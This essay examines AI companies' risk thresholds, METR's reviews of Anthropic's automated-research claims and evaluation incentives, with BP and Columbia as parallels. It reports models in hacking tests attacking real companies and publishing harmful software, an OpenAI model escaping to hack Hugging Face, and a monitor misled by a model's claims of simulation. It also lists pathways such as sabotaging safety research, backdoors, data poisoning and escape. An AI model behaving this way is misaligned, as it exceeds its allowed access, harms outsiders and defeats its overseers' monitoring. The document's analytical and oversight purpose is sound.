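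Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, and its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, without California's figures for deaths and damage. This is probably what Power would call decoupling, but it may help here, because staff who assess the risk do not have to treat the legal definition as the whole problem.

### Eight pathways to catastrophe

A threshold covers only a danger that somebody has listed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. An AI is misaligned, roughly, if it acts on reasoning that an informed person would find clearly objectionable. Anthropic lists eight pathways from misaligned AI to catastrophe, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden backdoors in code, poisoned training data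 for later models, and escape from the company's computers.

Most of the argument concerns whether current models could follow these pathways and whether Anthropic would stop them. Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment as a whole also depends on the risk from all other pathways being low, which it claims under the heading "Claim 7: Threat modeling is sufficient".

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, rejects Claim 7. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*, he accepts that the list is useful and necessary, but not that ruling out the eight pathways rules out everything else. He compares the list to a held-out test set, which developers keep out of a model's training so that its score reflects general ability. Anthropic prepared specially for the eight dangers, so its success on them, like a high score on questions used in training, is not good evidence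 about a ninth.

The list also affects what people and machines look for daily. Anthropic's automated monitors search for deception, sabotage, attempts to weaken security or avoid observation, and anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz would add a category for behaviour that the monitor cannot interpret. An odd but apparently harmless action could be the first sign of a new kind of danger, and a monitor that looks only for known kinds would probably miss it.

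The misalignment section also doesn't cover honest mistakes or sloppy work. Mowshowitz thinks this is a serious gap, and points to failures at OpenAI that led to its AI hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He sees most of the damage as an unintended side effect of what the AI was trying to do.

But there is evidence that people at Anthropic did look beyond the list. They raised their overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, even though the section was not designed for cyberattacks. They also reported several embarrassing failures in their safety procedures. Mowshowitz thinks they repeatedly concede a version of his objections in the report without changing its conclusions, but the new rating is at least one exception.

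The best defence of the list is that it gives reviewers specific claims to check. If Anthropic had written only that it had thought broadly about misalignment and considered the risk low, Mowshowitz could have disagreed but not shown where the reasoning failed. A reviewer can look for evidence that a model poisoned its successor's training data, but not for evidence about "all other dangers". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building outside assessments on this idea, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and reporting publicly. This would work well for the eight pathways. Claim 7 would be much harder to test, and the clearest evidence against it would be a disaster that fitted none of those pathways.

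How much a list leaves out depends on the danger. Mowshowitz is more willing to accept a list for weapons, because making them may involve a fixed set of bottlenecks that people can identify and check. He also shows what outsiders gain when a company attaches numbers to a scenario. He reports that Anthropic divides a catastrophe from a new biological weapon into three steps. It gives each threat actor a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade.

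Multiplying the three figures gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one actor. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times higher, which suggests that the calculation assumes ten actors. A reader who expects twenty can double the result. Mowshowitz thinks that the estimated chance of use is far too low, particularly for accidental release, and that large states would attempt it more often if they expected to succeed. These numbers are all judgments rather than test results, but listing them separately makes it easy for others to find the one they disagree with.

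Mowshowitz is less happy with a change that Anthropic made in May 2026 to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. He considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that route. The revision made the threshold more precise, but a model that helped in some other way could now stay below it.

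He expects companies to take their thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model crossed one without being dangerous, they would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. They would also treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed, even if it hadn't. This flexibility would help if the company had good judgment, but it would remove much of the reason for having a threshold, since outsiders could no longer predict what the company would do.

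### What evaluators need

Independent evaluators have interests of their own. They need access to models, money, and a product that companies, funders and journalists recognise.

Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, describes how these needs influence which tests get attention. Leicht supports using evaluations in policy, but he argues that evaluators have an incentive to show that a model *can* do something alarming, and much less incentive to find out how often it would. If a model schemes against its developers in a test, "the headline is almost as good with 1% as with 50%". Developers can benefit from such results too, because a frightening ability is also an impressive one. Here, measuring what a model can do crowds out the more useful measurement of how often it would do it.

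The results do not always settle arguments among people who distrust each other, which limits what Porter's numbers can do. Leicht compares the results to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. If a model schemes after testers prompt it to, worried readers notice the scheming and sceptical readers notice the prompt. A threshold for scheming would not help much, because the two sides would disagree about whether the model had reached it.

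Leicht also found that evaluators rarely said whether a company should release a model, partly because they had little influence on the decision and partly because such advice went beyond their role. They handed over their results and the company released the model. Leicht thinks everyone learns to ignore evaluations when companies repeatedly release models after alarming results, and that sceptics will later cite the lack of disaster as proof that the evaluators were wrong. He wants somebody, not necessarily the evaluators, to turn each set of results into a clear recommendation and to state whether the concern is about this model or about where the technology is heading, both of which require judgment beyond the scores.

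Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence go further in their criticism, arguing that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. The public has to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. They also think that evaluators depend too much on the companies for access, share too many staff and friends with them, and absorb money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for regulation. This last complaint is also about crowding out, but across the whole field instead of within one organisation.

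Defenders of evaluations reply that a law requiring safe models is easier to pass if people already know how to test them, and that evaluators' work helped bring about existing laws. They point out that financial regulators also recruit from banks, because few other people understand the business. Both sides' accounts of how evaluations affect regulation are plausible. But to show crowding out, the critics would need evidence that the same funders and researchers would otherwise have worked on regulation, and many might have done other technical research instead.

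Dependence on access is harder to dismiss. Anthropic rules out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A specialist evaluator may get its money elsewhere, but it cannot do much of its work unless those companies give it access. Late access also favours narrow tests, because an evaluator that receives a finished model shortly before release can score the model but learn little about how the company trained, used and monitored it.

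Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator itself. It would therefore benefit from the change it recommends, though its point about timing would hold whoever did the testing.

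## What happened when the tests for automated AI research ran out

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of its own researchers. The company had built tests for this purpose, but most had become too easy for the model.

Whether a model can do AI research matters because such a model can help build a better one, which can then do more of the research. In its February risk report, Anthropic named automated research as the threat most likely to transform the world. A government that led the process could gain enormous power very quickly, and if the AI had dangerous goals of its own, people might lose control altogether. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how likely this was, so the company gave no probability.

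### Sixteen people and a tick box

Anthropic published five kinds of evidence about Opus 4.6.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public benchmark | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| In-house tasks such as improving machine-learning code | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| In-house tasks based on Anthropic's own research projects | Scored 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out parity with an entry-level researcher |
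| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, according to Anthropic |
| Tracking the pace of improvement | Roughly steady over the past year, with low confidence |

The designer of the research tasks had set the 0.6 threshold by judgment, and the model scored just above it, so the test could no longer rule out the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic still concluded that the model was far from able to automate its research, but conceded that this was "getting harder to demonstrate" with concrete evaluations.

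The remaining evidence was the survey, in which Anthropic asked the 16 respondents whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Anthropic included people who maintain infrastructure to make the group more representative than its earlier surveys of heavy users. Respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They thought it had plenty of "raw power" but lacked taste, could not manage itself through a vague week-long task, and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. People learn about such weaknesses by working with a system, and none of the three sets of tasks would have revealed them.

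METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey, including the choice of answers. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. Even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low.

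Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and reported that they had been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short, which METR called a miscount in its original review. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but had no reason to think anybody applied strong pressure. Even so, Anthropic rechecked only the answers that implied higher risk, so mistakes in the other direction would have stayed in the results even if everyone was honest.

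The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff could see from the title and first line that the survey would help Anthropic rule ASL-4, its next level of protection, in or out. The label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that staff could judge these matters accurately, because the developers in its own trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. It rated the coarse answers and the doubtful accuracy as significant issues, and the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor ones.

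Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR's broader objection was that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. A survey about replacing researchers might not reveal this acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic reached its conclusion before those months of public use, so it was right, but on evidence that METR considered inadequate.

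Most of METR's suggestions were for better measurement. Anthropic could let people answer with any percentage, survey more of them and word the questions neutrally. It could also track algorithmic efficiency and spending on research, which might give earlier warning than asking staff whether a model could replace them.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, brought an unusually large jump in ability. According to a passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic's staff may well have been right, because they knew how they had made the advances, but outsiders could not check their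 account.

In July, a revised threshold for automated AI research took effect. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Whether or not METR's review prompted the change, the new threshold covers the danger METR had said the February argument missed.

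If *v* is the pace of progress now and *v*₀ the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, the first condition is

v / v₀ ≥ 2

Most of this depends on people's judgment. They must decide when AI began to contribute much, which earlier period counts as the fastest sustained one, what pace to expect next, and whether AI is a plausible cause. The threshold is still easier to argue about than "dramatic acceleration" without a number, because a critic can ask Anthropic for *v* and *v*₀.

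Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July and disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the rating for automated research as "low", with noticeably less conviction behind it. In February the rating had been "very low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was now writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and that the company believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

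Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report that it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

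A rough calculation supports METR. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 was as uncertain as METR's later benchmark estimate, which has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 on a logarithmic scale, where 1.97 and 2 are only 0.015 apart. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower this chance, perhaps by a lot. But readers could not tell from "not yet by a factor of 2" that the question was close.

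For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks but also sought other evidence of what the model could do. It sent Anthropic a questionnaire, interviewed a member of the company's team that tracks AI research, and used ten working days of access to run a few tests of its own. In one test, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report.

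### What METR found inside the company

METR had already begun a much closer investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR runs on donations and took no payment, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

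METR published two documents on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. As in the spring, METR accepted Anthropic's risk rating but disputed an important part of the case for it.

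In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of their case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report these figures from the assessment.

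| Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Growth in the index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same ratio under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | The same ratio when METR included models from all developers |
| About 12 | How many times faster staff thought the best internal model made their own work |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how difficult the tasks are, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph in several ways. One version that also fits the data quite well has a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrive, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

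METR saw two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was set too low. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If their scores overstate their models' abilities as a result, Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide.

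The estimate also depends on when it was made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure was about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and 1.9 once METR added recent unreleased models. Someone with data only on the public models could still have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then carried on as before.

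The ratio of 1.9 also isn't directly comparable with the threshold, because METR measured the new pace against the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. According to Brinsa, a slow stretch before late 2025 may make the later increase look larger than it is. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace had been 20% above its average for the period, for example, the same benchmark scores would give a ratio of about 1.6, well below the threshold.

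### How much of it is AI

The threshold's second condition requires a judgment about causes. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

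The 80% figure shows that people were using "a factor of two" for two different things. The threshold compares the current pace of progress with the past pace. In August, according to Benzinga, Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as it was, and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI the pace would be 1.18, so AI multiplies it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. A company could therefore truthfully say that AI had not doubled the speed of its research while being very close to a threshold for doubled progress.

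The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ordinary version of the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale trial and error to think before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly only in late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, rather than the whole industry's doubling twice, so Anthropic's speedup may have come from the same change in training, a year later.

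If this is right, *v*/*v*₀ could reach 2 while the second condition failed. METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025 fits part of this explanation. But METR also believed that AI was the main reason for the continuing acceleration, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this, so nostalgebraist and METR cannot properly argue the point in public.

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation without benchmark scores. IT之家 reported that the company used the tasks in its July work records to estimate that Claude led 26% of its internal AI research and development. This avoids arguments about trend lines, but someone has to decide whether Claude or a person led each kind of work. Anthropic's own staff or models presumably make that judgment, since few outsiders can see the records. Researchers may disagree about who led a project if a person suggested the idea in one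 sentence and Claude then wrote the code and ran the experiments.

The informal polls behind the figure of 12 depend even more on the raters. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Anyone who uses either number has to trust the raters, as readers of the February survey did.

### What the public could check

Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk, but redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, since publishing a faster way to improve models could speed up every developer. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

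Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

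The benchmark trend was therefore the part of METR's case that outsiders could discuss, though the team had reached its view partly on other evidence. A reader who learned that the trend was weak might conclude that the whole case was weak, and could not check whether this was true because of the redactions.

In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Before the end of November, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner pointed out that Anthropic based this declaration on what it expected from future models.

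### Did judgment return, or did it become a number?

On one reading of this case, judgment came back when the metrics failed. Anthropic set aside a score that had crossed the company's rule-out threshold and asked people who had worked with the model. It later interviewed the researchers behind Mythos Preview and let METR's staff question its employees for weeks. METR reached its conclusion without a formula, and its team was not unanimous. If testing had permanently crowded out judgment at Anthropic, the company would probably have followed the 0.6 threshold or built another test and waited for the score.

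The quality of this judgment was uneven, however. Anthropic asked 16 people a question that needed a careful argument, then summarised their answers as if it had run a test, reporting that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Their comments about taste and week-long tasks were more informative than that count, but METR found that the decision depended mainly on the survey's result.

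The other reading is that Anthropic did return to judgment but then reduced it to a single factor, so that attention went to the second digit. The August statement is the best evidence for this. Anthropic's staff had a central estimate just below two and serious doubts in both directions, but the public learned only that the answer was "not yet". METR then had to spend part of its review on whether 1.97 was better described as "less than two" or "roughly two".

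The danger does not change suddenly when AI progress reaches twice its previous speed. Cotra roughly estimates how much more research labour that doubling would take. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If those matter equally and the compute for experiments does not grow faster, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra estimates that labour would have to rise by a factor of roughly four to nine, and perhaps ten today because the easier ideas have already been found.

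Suppose, for simplicity, that algorithms supplied half of progress before the acceleration. Doubling the overall pace would then require algorithms to improve three times as fast and labour to rise ninefold. Reaching 1.97 times the old pace would require labour to rise about 8.6 times. Either increase would mean a qualitative shift in how the company works, and somebody would need to ask whether people could still follow and check what their AI systems were doing. The answer would hardly depend on whether the pace was just above or just below two.

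The threshold did matter for Anthropic's obligations. Under its policy, crossing it can require the company to commission a full outside review if its report leaves out important information. Anthropic therefore has a reason to care about a difference of 0.03, which is why outsiders might distrust its claim that the threshold has not yet been crossed. In this case, Anthropic gave METR access two days before publishing the August report, so whether anyone checked its work does not seem to have depended on the threshold.

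The number also did some good. METR could say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold only because Anthropic had said where the threshold was. In February, nobody outside the company could have held it to a phrase such as "far from being able to fully automate" research. The factor of two let critics question the baseline, the cause and the choice of models, and each argument revealed something about the underlying situation.

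Mowshowitz's view that companies will take thresholds seriously but not literally fits Anthropic's actions in November better than those in August. In August, Anthropic applied the threshold literally: its estimate was just under two, and it reported that it had not reached two. In November, it acted because of where it expected its models to be, before anyone had established whether the measured figure was above the threshold. An early-warning threshold probably ought to work this way, but it also means that Anthropic's expectations, which outsiders cannot easily check, influenced the decision more than the benchmark trend did.

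I find no clear sign in this sequence that metrics reduced the amount of judgment at Anthropic.

Anthropic's staff used more judgment as the tests saturated, which fits the idea that people return to judgment when tests stop working. Metrics had a clearer effect on what the company told the public. The August statement left out most of the uncertainty that staff had expressed in private, and wording it in terms of the threshold made this easy.

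### How far one company can stand for the rest

Outsiders can reconstruct this case only because Anthropic published so much of it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. METR could not have found the miscount if Anthropic had not published its survey, so the number of known mistakes is a poor way to compare Anthropic with its rivals.

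The shortage of useful tests is probably common to the whole industry. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded from METR's evaluations of public models that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Other companies' safety teams must therefore be facing similar limits, but they may respond differently. One might rely on a few senior researchers, and another might keep reporting scores from tests that no longer rule anything out.

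METR's pilot earlier in the year covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, with a few exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the pilot examined whether AI agents could start rogue deployments, and the public has no equally detailed account of how Google, Meta and OpenAI decide whether AI is speeding up their research.

Their thresholds also differ. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would be far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's framework, but it might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI could therefore report that it was below its own threshold even if its research were moving faster than Anthropic's.

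## Cases where good safety numbers hid a growing danger

A company can truthfully report good safety numbers while a danger it does not measure gets worse. In the best-documented case, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170 on 23 March 2005. BP had tracked injuries at its refineries for years, and the rates had been improving.

### Injury rates at Texas City

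Workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened, liquid flowed into a drum and out of the top of its stack, and the vapour exploded. The people killed were in or near temporary office trailers close by. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists faulty instruments, tired operators and a poor control-room display among the problems during the restart.

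Engineers distinguish personal safety, which is about falls, cuts and burns, from process safety, which is about keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment. American companies usually track personal safety with a standard rate:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred people working full time for a year put in about 200,000 hours, so a rate of 1 means one injury per hundred workers a year. Managers can lower the rate with better boots, handrails and training, which all protect people. But a pipe can corrode to a third of its thickness without changing the rate, which rises only if the pipe bursts and injures someone.

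At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up an eleven-member panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel found that BP had significantly improved personal safety and had mistaken this for a sign that process safety was acceptable, Izundu reported. The panel's consultants found that staff had ignored dangerously thin pipes, left equipment tests overdue and failed to learn from near misses, the trade magazine ISHN reported.

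A long period without an explosion is not much better evidence of safety than a low injury rate. Suppose a well-run refinery has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year and a badly run one has a 10% chance. The well-run refinery has about a 90% chance of going five years without an explosion, and the badly run one has a 59% chance. After five years without an explosion, workers who started with no idea which kind of refinery they were in should be only about 60% confident that it is well run. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that such periods can also lead to complacency.

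BP had several warnings, which the Chemical Safety Board's report describes at length in its chapter on BP's safety culture. A 2002 study warned of a major accident at the site. A 2003 internal audit described the infrastructure as poor, and a review the next year pointed to "systemic underlying issues". BP's key risks for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone". The chapter also covers budget cuts in 1999–2000 and 2005.

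Texas City comes close to the evidence the thesis needs. People made a judgment at the time, senior managers were reassured by a number that suggested the opposite, and the explosion showed that the judgment was right. The case therefore supports the claims that judgment lost influence and that decisions suffered. It is weaker evidence that measurement was the cause, because a manager who knew that injury rates do not measure corrosion might still have cut the maintenance budget to save money.

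It is also unclear whether BP's leaders saw the warnings. Carolyn Merritt, chairman of the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" process safety audits, according to Claims Journal (2007). If they never got the audits, the failure was in reporting, but if they got them and still found the injury rates reassuring, that looks more like surrogation (treating a proxy as the goal).

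The clearest evidence that a metric displaced other work comes from the regulator. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose many of its inspections based on high injury rates. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that this focus had reduced OSHA's attention to rarer catastrophes, CBS News reported. OSHA had made only one process safety inspection at the Texas City refinery, in 1998, although the refinery had had several fatal accidents in 30 years. This supports the claim about causation, but the metric displaced a type of inspection, which is only one part of strategic judgment.

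After its investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP appoint a director with expertise in process safety. It also recommended that BP's executives adopt new safety indicators rather than measure less.

### Engineers who wanted pictures of a wing

Three members of the Baker panel had earlier worked on the aftermath of the Columbia space shuttle disaster. During the shuttle's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. NASA engineers worried about the damage and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing the seven astronauts aboard.

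The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers had in effect required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The engineers could not show that they needed pictures without the information the pictures would have given them. Foam had come off on most earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers saw it as a maintenance problem.

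The Columbia case supports the claim that judgment lost influence, and probably the claim that decisions got worse, since NASA later concluded that a rescue might have been possible. It does not show that growing use of metrics was responsible. Managers demanded data and then turned down a chance to collect some. The engineers also had a computer model of debris damage, which predicted that the foam might have gone through the shuttle's protective tiles. They used their own judgment to discount that prediction, because the model usually exaggerated damage and had been calibrated on much smaller debris.

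### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its safety tests had harmed outsiders. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how good a model is at hacking. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information, the "flag". The basic result is easy to score because the model either finds the flag or does not.

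Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Some models that could not reach their fictional target then attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that neither company knew about the open connection. The number of flags a model found could not have revealed the open connection, because that number did not depend on where the model had looked.

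Anthropic began reviewing old test runs only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and found three incidents within a day. It had reached two of the victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, which brought the total from six test runs to seven.

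| Model | Runs | What happened | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software, which 15 real systems installed | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it realised the target was real | July |

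In July, Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic has not published how many of those runs actually had an open connection, but *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's review, treats 141,006 as that number. If the connection was open in 1,000 runs, for example, about one in 140 of them led to an attack on a real system, and if it was open in 100, about one in 14 did.

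The first search had also missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked which models, dates and tests the 141,006 runs covered and whether Anthropic could confirm that only three incidents had occurred. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

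In April, before any of this came to light, Anthropic made a strategic judgment that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Staff monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but the company generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest incident, from January, therefore went unnoticed for about seven months.

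The open connection gives little support to the claim that metrics crowd out strategic judgment. No public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic worried about the connection and was overruled because of a good score, although Casar's office asked whether anyone had warned the company. Neglect is a simpler explanation, and more measurement would have helped. Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the tests live.

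### Alignment scores before release

The closer parallel with BP's injury rates is Anthropic's pre-release audit of how its models tend to behave, which gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic also had not closely tracked what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Mythos 5 "very low" in one copy of the model's system card and "low" in another.

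Anthropic later built a simulation of the missing kind of exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in real use, because the software that ran the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The gap between the models is still large, and the earlier audit gave no warning of it.

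Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included a few early exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic left these out of the second version because it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the variation seen between past training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

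A difference within the usual variation can still be real. Suppose the second version was truly worse by one standard deviation of the scores that repeated training runs would produce. A conventional significance test on one run of each version would detect that difference only about 11% of the time. A result like Anthropic's is therefore weak evidence that two versions are equally safe.

This decision supports the claim that metrics lead to worse decisions, because a weak metric made the less safe version look acceptable. It doesn't show that measurement displaced judgment, since the deciding factor was the opinion of employees who had used both versions and were comparing how usable they found each one.

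Anthropic's monitoring had a similar weakness. When the company later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor, also an AI model, to judge the actions harmless. Once Anthropic removed this written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, by contrast, access to a model's reasoning had helped a monitor catch more cheating. A low number of flags could therefore mean either that a model had behaved well or that its written reasoning had misled the monitor.

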